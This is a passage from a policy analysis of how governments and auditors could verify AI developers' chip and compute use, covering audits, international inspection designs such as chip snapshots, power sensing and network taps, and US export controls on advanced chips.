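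Auditors can also check these figures against one another. A longer run on more chips should use more operations, and a model trained with more compute and data should usually be more capable. Northgate's 30,000 training chips can perform about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation. If Northgate reported a ninety-day run on all of them but only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an auditor would ask why the total was about two-thirds lower. Utilisation might have been low, in which case the job logs should show it.

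Site visits let inspectors check these records against the actual hardware. They can match serial numbers with delivery records, look for chips that aren't on the list and check that the logging software runs on every machine. A company could move or disconnect equipment before an announced visit, so at least some visits should be unannounced. In a rented data centre, both the landlord and the developer would need to give inspectors the right to enter. Site visits wouldn't reveal a site the inspectors had never heard of, though a utility's records or a former employee might.

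Evaluators who work inside the company see more than visitors do. They can watch jobs as they start, draw samples without notice and ask an engineer why a supposed safety experiment needs the newest training code. If Northgate kept its commitment to give them the same access as its safety team, they could also attend the meetings where researchers plan their work. The evaluators might become too friendly with the people they watch, so a regulator could rotate them and have someone else recheck a few of their decisions.

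Employees are the most likely to know about a deliberate deception. Thousands of undeclared chips would need people to install them, maintain them and use the results, and any of those people could report the deception. They would need a confidential way to reach the regulator, protection against dismissal, and assurance that their confidentiality agreements could not prevent them from reporting. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but its protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A technician who noticed unlisted chips might not qualify. A compute licence should therefore protect anyone who works on the hardware or the logs, including contractors.

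### Audits in practice

METR's 2026 review of Anthropic came fairly close to a compute audit, although it had a different purpose. Its team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, data on training compute and staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models. They needed the compute data to rule out faster growth in training compute as a simpler explanation for the acceleration, and were confident that it was not the cause. They did not check how Anthropic divided its compute between research, customers and safety.

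The review shows how much an outside check depends on the company's cooperation. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

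METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. A compute audit could use similar terms. The public would see the percentages and learn which conclusions rested on secret evidence, and the regulator would see that evidence. The regulator's access would be new, since readers of METR's report have to trust METR.

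An auditor's independence also depends on who pays it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the computing credits METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but rules on licensing and liability limit the favours an auditor can do for a client. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to work much like accounting firms. California has moved in that direction with SB 813, a measure to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

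Voluntary audits will probably begin sooner. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also promised that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and would aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. But the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors are to check model safety, so a company could comply without showing anyone how it divides its compute.

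The same auditors could also check compute if the companies asked them to or a new law required it. Lifland and colleagues recommend testing the checks before any cap depends on them, for instance with a trial in which the government verifies how much compute a company uses to serve customers. They also recommend that companies and the government choose and vet individual auditors in advance. SB 27's cap would start long before independent checks of it, so a trial in early 2027 could give the regulator some experience of checking the figures.

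## Checking chip use between governments that do not trust each other

An auditor who doubts Northgate's log can compare it with delivery records, electricity readings and its landlords' accounts. But if Northgate's own government wanted to hide a training run, it could order the seller, the power company and the landlords to falsify all of these. An agreement between rival governments has to account for that possibility. It also has to protect the country where the chips are (the host), because an inspector with enough access to confirm what a chip is doing may be able to steal a model's weights.

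Most designs assume that the host is a "covert adversary", a cryptography term for a party that cheats only if it will probably go undetected. Inspectors then need only a good chance of catching a violation, rather than a way to prevent every one, and a host that refuses an inspection gives itself away. The assumption fails for a government willing to break the agreement openly, but such a government has no need to fool inspectors.

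Like a company's auditors, inspectors must account for nearly all of the chips and establish what the declared ones are doing. But inspectors must establish what the chips are doing without learning the host government's secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, breaks these tasks into four questions. Does the host have hidden data centres? Do its declared data centres run undeclared jobs? Are the declared jobs what the host says they are? Do those jobs comply with the rules? A cheating host has to get past only one of these checks, so the arrangement is about as reliable as its weakest check. The paper covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly excludes consumer graphics cards, and leaves to later research whether they could be used for a violation.

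### Shavit's design

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model), Shavit (2023) proposed a five-step way to do both tasks for large training runs.

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, a chip's firmware briefly stops the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in fake weights just before each copy. The firmware then computes a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing it. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust, and the developer keeps the copy.
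2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
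4. For each hash, the developer has to supply the transcript of the run that produced it. Inspectors recompute a few segments, each from one checkpoint to the next, and see whether they get nearly the same weights. They do this on a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connection, which tells them whether the transcript passed but does not show them the data. The same cluster can test whether the run broke a rule, for instance by using too much compute.
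5. Governments track every chip from the factory to its final owner and keep a shared directory, so that the host cannot train on chips the inspectors have never heard of. When Shavit wrote, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips.

Inspectors can sample because a large run leaves traces on many chips. If p is the chance of detection they want, q the share of the host's chips that a one-year run would occupy, and m the chance that a chip on the run saved at least one snapshot in a month, then Shavit's formula comes to:

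checks per year = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × m)

With one snapshot every ten days, m is about 95%. The table gives Shavit's results for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, assuming all the chips are H100s.

| Size of run | Host with 1,000 chips | Host with 100,000 chips | Host with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 checks a year | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
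| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | – | – | 58 |

For a company with Northgate's 60,000 H100-equivalents and a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives about 460 checks a year, or fewer than 40 a month. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first 10^25 FLOP of a run would not show that the developer had exceeded the limit.

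Shavit also estimated that with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take about 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With the 20 million chips that Epoch AI estimates had shipped by late 2025, the number would double to about 460. Enforcing the 10^24 FLOP ban in MIRI's draft treaty would take ten times as many, about 4,600. Lower thresholds therefore take more inspectors to verify, as well as placing a greater burden on developers.

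The design has some gaps that its author acknowledges. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 may lack the necessary security features. Data-centre chips also run climate models and other scientific work. Firmware can't reliably distinguish this work from AI training, so some chips would need exemptions.

The hardest problem is forgery. Researchers had already developed "proof of learning", in which a developer shows its checkpoints to prove that it trained a model, but others soon found ways to fake the evidence. Shavit needs a stronger version because a government hiding a training run knows the real transcript and might spend as much compute on a forgery as on the training itself. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. They would also have to generate the starting weights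 from a known formula, so that they couldn't pass off one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Shavit left finding a method that is both efficient and provably secure to future research.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers of checks. Governments could in principle use any one of them to answer all four of the questions the paper poses.

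| Layer | What inspectors have to trust | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' designers and factories | Openly tested security hardware in leading chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined | Taps for the fastest links, and software to interpret the traffic |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | The sensors and a trusted cluster | Tamper-proof enclosures, and tests for forged records |
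| Whistleblower programmes | Some employees' willingness to report | Safe contact with inspectors |
| Staff interviews | Employees' inability to lie well together | An agreed list of questions |
| National intelligence | Each country's own agencies | Little |

The chip-based layer would reveal the most. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could sign a record of every job. Confidential Computing is a hardware feature that lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program they have both inspected and receive only the agreed result. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software.

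That pilot involved partners who wanted it to work. Baker and colleagues expect current chips to fail against a hostile government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the technology suits checks on single chips better than checks on frontier training runs until it is ready for whole clusters.

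If a fixed test isn't enough, someone has to examine the results and decide what to test next, and that person could carry secrets out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues that Baker and colleagues cite, suggests that human auditors could volunteer to work in physical isolation. AI auditors are another possibility, since their operators could wipe their memory afterwards.

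Taps and sensors can be added to chips already in data centres. Both sides could examine these devices, and their makers could design them for security alone. But the devices only monitor a chip from outside, and precise checks might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

The layers that rely on people could start at short notice. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. A government hiding a project of that size would have to keep everyone involved quiet. It could instead use a small, closely watched group, which gets easier as AI takes over more of the research. The layers that rely on people may therefore become less useful as the research they are meant to monitor speeds up. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could still be evaded until research on them has made substantial progress. They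 recommend pilots, then test attacks by expert teams, then mass production.

### Measuring chips from outside

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, inspectors confirm the entries, and the host shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose inspectors confirmed 95% of Northgate's computing over ninety days. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 5% could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the inspectors would not need to know what it was used for.

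Inspectors could confirm entries by re-running some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They could also look for signs of training in a chip's power use, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, but would be difficult to make robust against a determined cheat.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that two earlier studies each used labelled examples to teach a classifier to recognise AI training. The classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate, but one caught only 43% of training disguised in a way not included in its examples.

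Kimpson took the opposite approach. A sensor clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a program to recognize permitted work (answering queries and sitting idle) and flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

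The method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work, and the host's own chips have to produce it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the program missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to know exactly what a chip is running while they record it. The experiment also used a single chip and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Nobody adjusted the disguises to defeat this particular program.

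Estimating how much a chip has computed is harder than recognising what kind of work it does. The energy one operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the host controls. A host could run its declared work efficiently, claim that it was inefficient, and use the energy saved for secret work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these effects on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire declared capacity, because the hidden work could use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41% of capacity.

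With every extra restriction considered, including re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. That is a large improvement, but 5.9% of Northgate's peak capacity would still be about 2.8 × 10^25 operations in ninety days, nearly three times the EU's threshold. Power meters could help enforce a ban on very large runs by a company of this size, but not a ban starting at 10^25 operations.

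### A system without shared trust

Several of these designs need a computer that both sides trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, reports that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics for nuclear inspections and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's system would let each government rely on its own devices and check the other's.

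The host divides its chips into groups, perhaps a few hundred each for inference, and every cable leaving a group passes through a tap. Simple circuits in the tap, with no software to hack, turn all the traffic into hashes. The host stores the original traffic, and only the hashes leave the site. A glass splitter sends the host an identical copy of the tap's output, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.

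Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The host must bring the matching traffic into a sealed room at the data centre, and the host fails the check if that traffic doesn't produce the same hashes. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each cluster re-runs the job, and a result leaves the room only if all of them agree.

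The clusters can even use fast chips that their owners don't trust. A small, secure device gives such a chip the inputs of a job but withholds the output that the host claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

Both sides still have to trust the wiring, the one-way links, the guards and the glass splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. They also need defences against a host that smuggles data past the taps by radio or through the power lines.

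Cankaya wants a system made from parts that manufacturers already sell, which governments could install within weeks or months for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. These are design requirements, and nobody has built the whole system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the tap. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating whether splitters work at the speeds of the links inside data centres. Nobody has yet made a hard-wired version of the filter that would remove hidden messages from network traffic.

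Declared training runs are also harder to check, because the chips in a run exchange far more data than a group of chips doing inference. Inspectors would need to put a whole training cluster behind one set of taps or sample its internal links. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. This approach might expose secret training on chips that the host had declared for inference, but it could not confirm what happened in declared training runs, which most of the proposed agreements would limit.

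Neither paper covers how to find undeclared data centres. A reader of the version posted on LessWrong objected that the system fails without chip tracking that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed and called this more a political problem than a technical one. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is eleven times Northgate's entire stock, which shows how large the problem could be.

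### Re-running a job exactly

Shavit's and Cankaya's designs both depend on repeating a job and comparing the results, but rounding can make two runs of the same job give slightly different numbers even when nobody cheats. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip splits very long sums into parts, and the order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests it handles at once.

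A host could exploit such differences by blaming a suspicious mismatch on rounding or by hiding messages in the last digits of its results. If inspectors accept approximate matches, they must decide how large a difference to allow.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested how much of this variation is truly random. The experiments ran unmodified inference software on rented Nvidia chips. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type at two cloud companies, when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips were held fixed. A major update of the CUDA software library, from version 11.8 to 12.1, shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while the update from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. The only real randomness came from the "atomic" additions used by some compressed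 models, in which parallel parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In one test it predicted 71 million intermediate values from part of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and all of them matched the values from the real chip. Inspectors could therefore check a job without owning the same hardware as the host, provided the host recorded its setup and the batch size at every step. If the recorded setup were false, the inspectors' values would not match the host's.

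The checks would be fairly cheap. Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could re-run 3,200 requests in a day, which would give a 96% chance of catching a host that falsifies 0.1% of its records. Imitating the chips' rounding would take at least ten times as many processors, but even 30 would cost very little compared with a large data centre.

Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the sealed room by letting the host prove cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. One existing system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips at that rate could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests to a fleet of 200,000 chips had broken the rules. Each proof would take about ten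 times as much computation for a model a hundred times as large. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet built one that reproduces a chip's exact rounding.

All of Cankaya's exact matches come from inference. Training adds steps that often use atomic additions. Repeatable alternatives exist, and DeepSeek already uses them, but an exact match would require every part of the training software to be repeatable. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that "a hash mismatch proves nothing" because a repeated training run would not match to the last bit. It suggests exact checks for the repeatable parts and, for the rest, perhaps a statistical comparison with the range of results that honest runs produce.

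*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays of parts of its training. The method worked in tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models, and added little work for the developer. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the record-checking step in Shavit's design. However, the method is meant to let scientists trust each other's results, and a government could put far more effort into a forgery than a dishonest researcher would.

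### Easy and hard promises

The location of a declared chip is the simplest thing to verify. An inspector reads the serial number and compares it with the directory, and a random sample is enough to show whether the directory is broadly accurate. Shavit's inspections already include this check. It is much harder to show that no undeclared chips exist, especially chips sold before anyone kept a directory.

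Inspectors could also become fairly confident that no very large training run took place on the declared chips, because the host would have to hide it from snapshots, power readings, chip-hour accounts and employees. Small workloads are much easier to hide. One chip is enough to remove a model's safety training, and a run that uses one chip in ten thousand is too small to detect with any measurement that has a 5% error. Shavit concludes that enforcing rules on small runs at the hardware level would mean monitoring people's personal computers, and rejects this on ethical grounds.

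As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous work can be done with little compute. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI development while governments prepare defences, and don't expect it to hold back a particular capability indefinitely.

A promise to run only approved models is moderately hard to check. Inspectors can re-run a sampled job to find out which weights produced the output, then compare those weights with a list of approved models. Deciding whether an approved model was put to a forbidden use is harder because it takes judgement. Cankaya would give this job to AI inspectors, which he expects to screen millions of jobs a day. If they wrongly flagged one job in a thousand, each million jobs would produce 1,000 false alarms. Commenters on the LessWrong version warned that a cheat could hide among these false alarms until inspectors learned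 to ignore them. Cankaya wants the two governments to agree in advance how investigators would tell a fault from a violation, but has not worked out the procedure.

Intent is even harder to check. An exact replay can prove that a developer ran a certain experiment on certain data, but it can't show whether the aim was to make models safer or more capable. Lifland and colleagues would address this within one country by requiring companies to publish their safety research, but rival governments may not want to publish work that helps the other side.

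Some of Northgate's commitments would therefore need rewriting before a foreign government could check them. Its promises to list its chips and report large runs could stay much as they are. The 40% cap on capabilities R&D would have to become a limit on something inspectors can recognise, such as total training compute, although this would also restrict safety experiments. The 60-day waiting period would be easier to check if it banned all use of the new model inside the company, because inspectors could then look for the model's weights without having to work out what each job is for. But the company could not use its best model for safety and security work during those 60 days.

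## Conditions the United States has put on foreign chip purchases

The United States already decides how many advanced chips many foreign buyers can have, even without an inspection treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and has since tried several times to set terms for other countries too. Much like a compute holder under a domestic scheme, a foreign company that needs an export licence must get approval before it buys, and BIS can attach conditions to that approval.

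BIS counts chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so dividing a TPP limit by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last week in office. Buyers would get access to large clusters if they accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). These terms are close to Belfield's bargain, but they apply to foreign buyers.

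The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this for most buyers depending on where they were headquartered. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a licence. BIS would normally refuse buyers from China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Buyers from all other countries, including Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, were in the middle tier, where the treatment of a purchase depended on its quantity.

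A middle-tier buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* calls such quantities "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". At 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days. But the allowance renewed each calendar year, so a buyer could have had 5,100 H100s after three years, enough to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in one ninety-day run. The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and the exporter sent the certificate to BIS. Sales had to go directly to the buyer, which kept distributors from hiding the final destination.

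Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a quota for the whole country. BIS would presume approval until the country had received 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and would then refuse further licences. A government could double its country's quota by giving the United States certain assurances. A Brazilian company the size of Northgate, with 60,000 H100-equivalents, would have exceeded Brazil's basic quota alone. A smaller Brazilian company could have been refused a licence because a larger one had ordered first.

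Approved data-centre operators were exempt from the quota. Companies from the first tier could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world and limited where they put their chips but not how many they had in total. An American cloud company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. For a company with Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, the single-country limit came to 350,000, seven times the quota shared by all ordinary buyers in that country. Companies from the middle tier could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time. The White House put their ceiling at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

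In return, both the owner and the operator of a data centre had to pass a review by several government agencies. They promised to protect the chips and data, vet staff, follow rules on acceptable use, keep records and accept audits. They also had to disclose business ties with governments and armed forces in embargoed countries. An operator with universal status had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security 180 days before it received chips at a new site and 60 days before it moved chips between countries. A compute licence would need checkable duties like these, and they largely overlap with the security clauses in Northgate's model commitment.

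The rule also restricted the export of model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about double the largest training runs at the time, unless their weights were public. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen whenever someone released a stronger open model. The rule covered a closed model built on an open one only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. A similar test would largely solve the fine-tuning problem in Anthropic's leaked bill.

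One condition concerned training, though it did not require anyone to show that a model was safe. To buy without a licence, companies in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent customers from outside the first tier enough computing power to train a model above the weight threshold. A French cloud company could therefore have trained such a model for a Japanese customer but not for an Indian one.

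### Why the rule never took effect

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan defended the rule as a way to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. BIS officials added that advanced models could help people build chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. A country quota addresses these dangers only indirectly, because it limits how much computing power a country has but not how buyers use it.

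In *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that officials had finished the rule in the administration's final days without formally consulting the industry. It called the rule poorly calibrated and rejected as "simply incorrect" the government's claim that most AI technology would be unaffected. The association represents companies that lose sales under any quota, so its opposition was predictable. Its point about calibration still has some merit, because the same limit of 50,000 H100s would have applied to a country of a million people and a country of a billion, and that number of chips provides a smaller lead every year.

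The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS issued three documents instead: a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice to industry on preventing diversion (the illegal rerouting of chips to a forbidden buyer), and guidance on China's own advanced chips. Formal repeal took another eighteen months. Until then, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still reflected how the government interpreted older law.

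BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows whether operators would have kept their security promises or whether the agency could have checked them. The rule is better evidence of how politically durable such conditions are. Its conditions disappeared within four months of publication, whereas a data centre takes years to plan and build.

### Terms negotiated buyer by buyer

The Trump administration then approved large sales individually. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so each company could receive close to 90,000 H100-equivalents, more than the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a whole country. BIS was to oversee compliance,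 but the announcement did not specify the requirements, so outsiders could not check whether a buyer had met them.

Under an executive order of July 2025, the Commerce Department also set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. The International Trade Administration's *AI Exports Program RFI* (2025) says that groups of companies applying for support must name their target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and comply with export controls. The programme gives buyers a reason to accept American terms, but its main purpose is to win markets. Pressure to increase sales may make an agency reluctant to refuse them.

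In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing applications to export certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, qualifies. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the exporter must certify that there are enough of these chips for American customers and that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance, and the Chinese buyer must have adequate security and check its own customers.

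The January rule also limits an exporter's sales of each product to China, measured in total processing performance, to half of its sales in the United States. If Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could sell 500,000 to China, about three-quarters of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled there through 2025. Because the limit applies to the seller, one Chinese company could in principle buy the whole amount, subject to BIS's review, so the rule does little to control how much compute any single holder accumulates. The laboratory test only confirms that a chip is slow enough to export, so BIS can't use it to learn what models someone will train on the chip.

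A draft from March 2026 came much closer to a compute threshold. It would have given orders of up to about 1,000 GB300s a light review. Buyers ordering more would have needed advance approval and might have had to admit inspectors. Above about 200,000 GB300s, the buyer's government would have had to make security commitments and invest in the United States.

The two boundaries were roughly 2,500 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster just inside the light band could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, slightly less than the EU's threshold. The top band started at nearly half the size of Colossus 2, and the Brazilian company with 60,000 H100-equivalents would have fallen in the middle band. Of all the American export schemes, this one best fits Heim and Koessler's principle that crude measures should trigger light duties. The investment condition had a different purpose, because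 investing in the United States does not make a data centre abroad any safer. The administration withdrew the draft within weeks.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For a long time, a Chinese company that export controls barred from buying restricted chips could still rent them in Malaysia or elsewhere. BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule that took effect on publication.

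The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. That is stricter than the 1,000 chips in the 2023 licence memo. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

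The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. This resembles the counting rules in MIRI's draft treaty and has a similar weakness. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites with different owners, each site would be under the threshold, but the 7,000 chips together could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. BIS might well consider the sites linked if the developer coordinated them over the internet, but each owner would see only what happened at its own site.

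Exporters and data centres have to do most of the checking, and must investigate who their customers are, including indirect owners. The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it switches to Chinese customers above the threshold. Sites that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or stop the service, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS uses this threat because it cannot easily remove chips that are already installed, a problem that domestic licensing proposals mostly do not address.

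The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Someone therefore has to check that a cluster described as a recommender system is not training a language model, but auditors and inspectors still struggle to obtain the workload evidence this requires.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Brazilian company would need a licence for even one chip, while an American-owned competitor in Brazil could install thousands without one. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

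*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. House Democrats have since asked for records of an investigation into suspected chip diversion through Singapore, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

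AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that by early December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that the rule had delayed or cancelled. That sum would rent about 800,000 H100s for a year at $1.80 an hour each, though some of the contracts probably ran longer. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to chips inside China and keep only inference abroad. If so, the rule would slow them down, but it would also move their largest training runs to China, where American licence conditions have no force.

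### Smuggling and chip-location laws

Conditions on legal buyers have little effect if other buyers can get the same chips illegally. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1,000 watts per H100, that would be around 1.5 million H100s, near the top of Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025 and newer chips do more work per watt. Both estimates suggest that smugglers have moved many times more chips than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries to buy.

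In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Even if the entire sum had gone to H100s at their launch price, it would have bought about 74,000 of them, a ninth of Epoch AI's middle estimate. In June the Commerce Department said it had closed a loophole that could have let chips reach embargoed countries through third countries.

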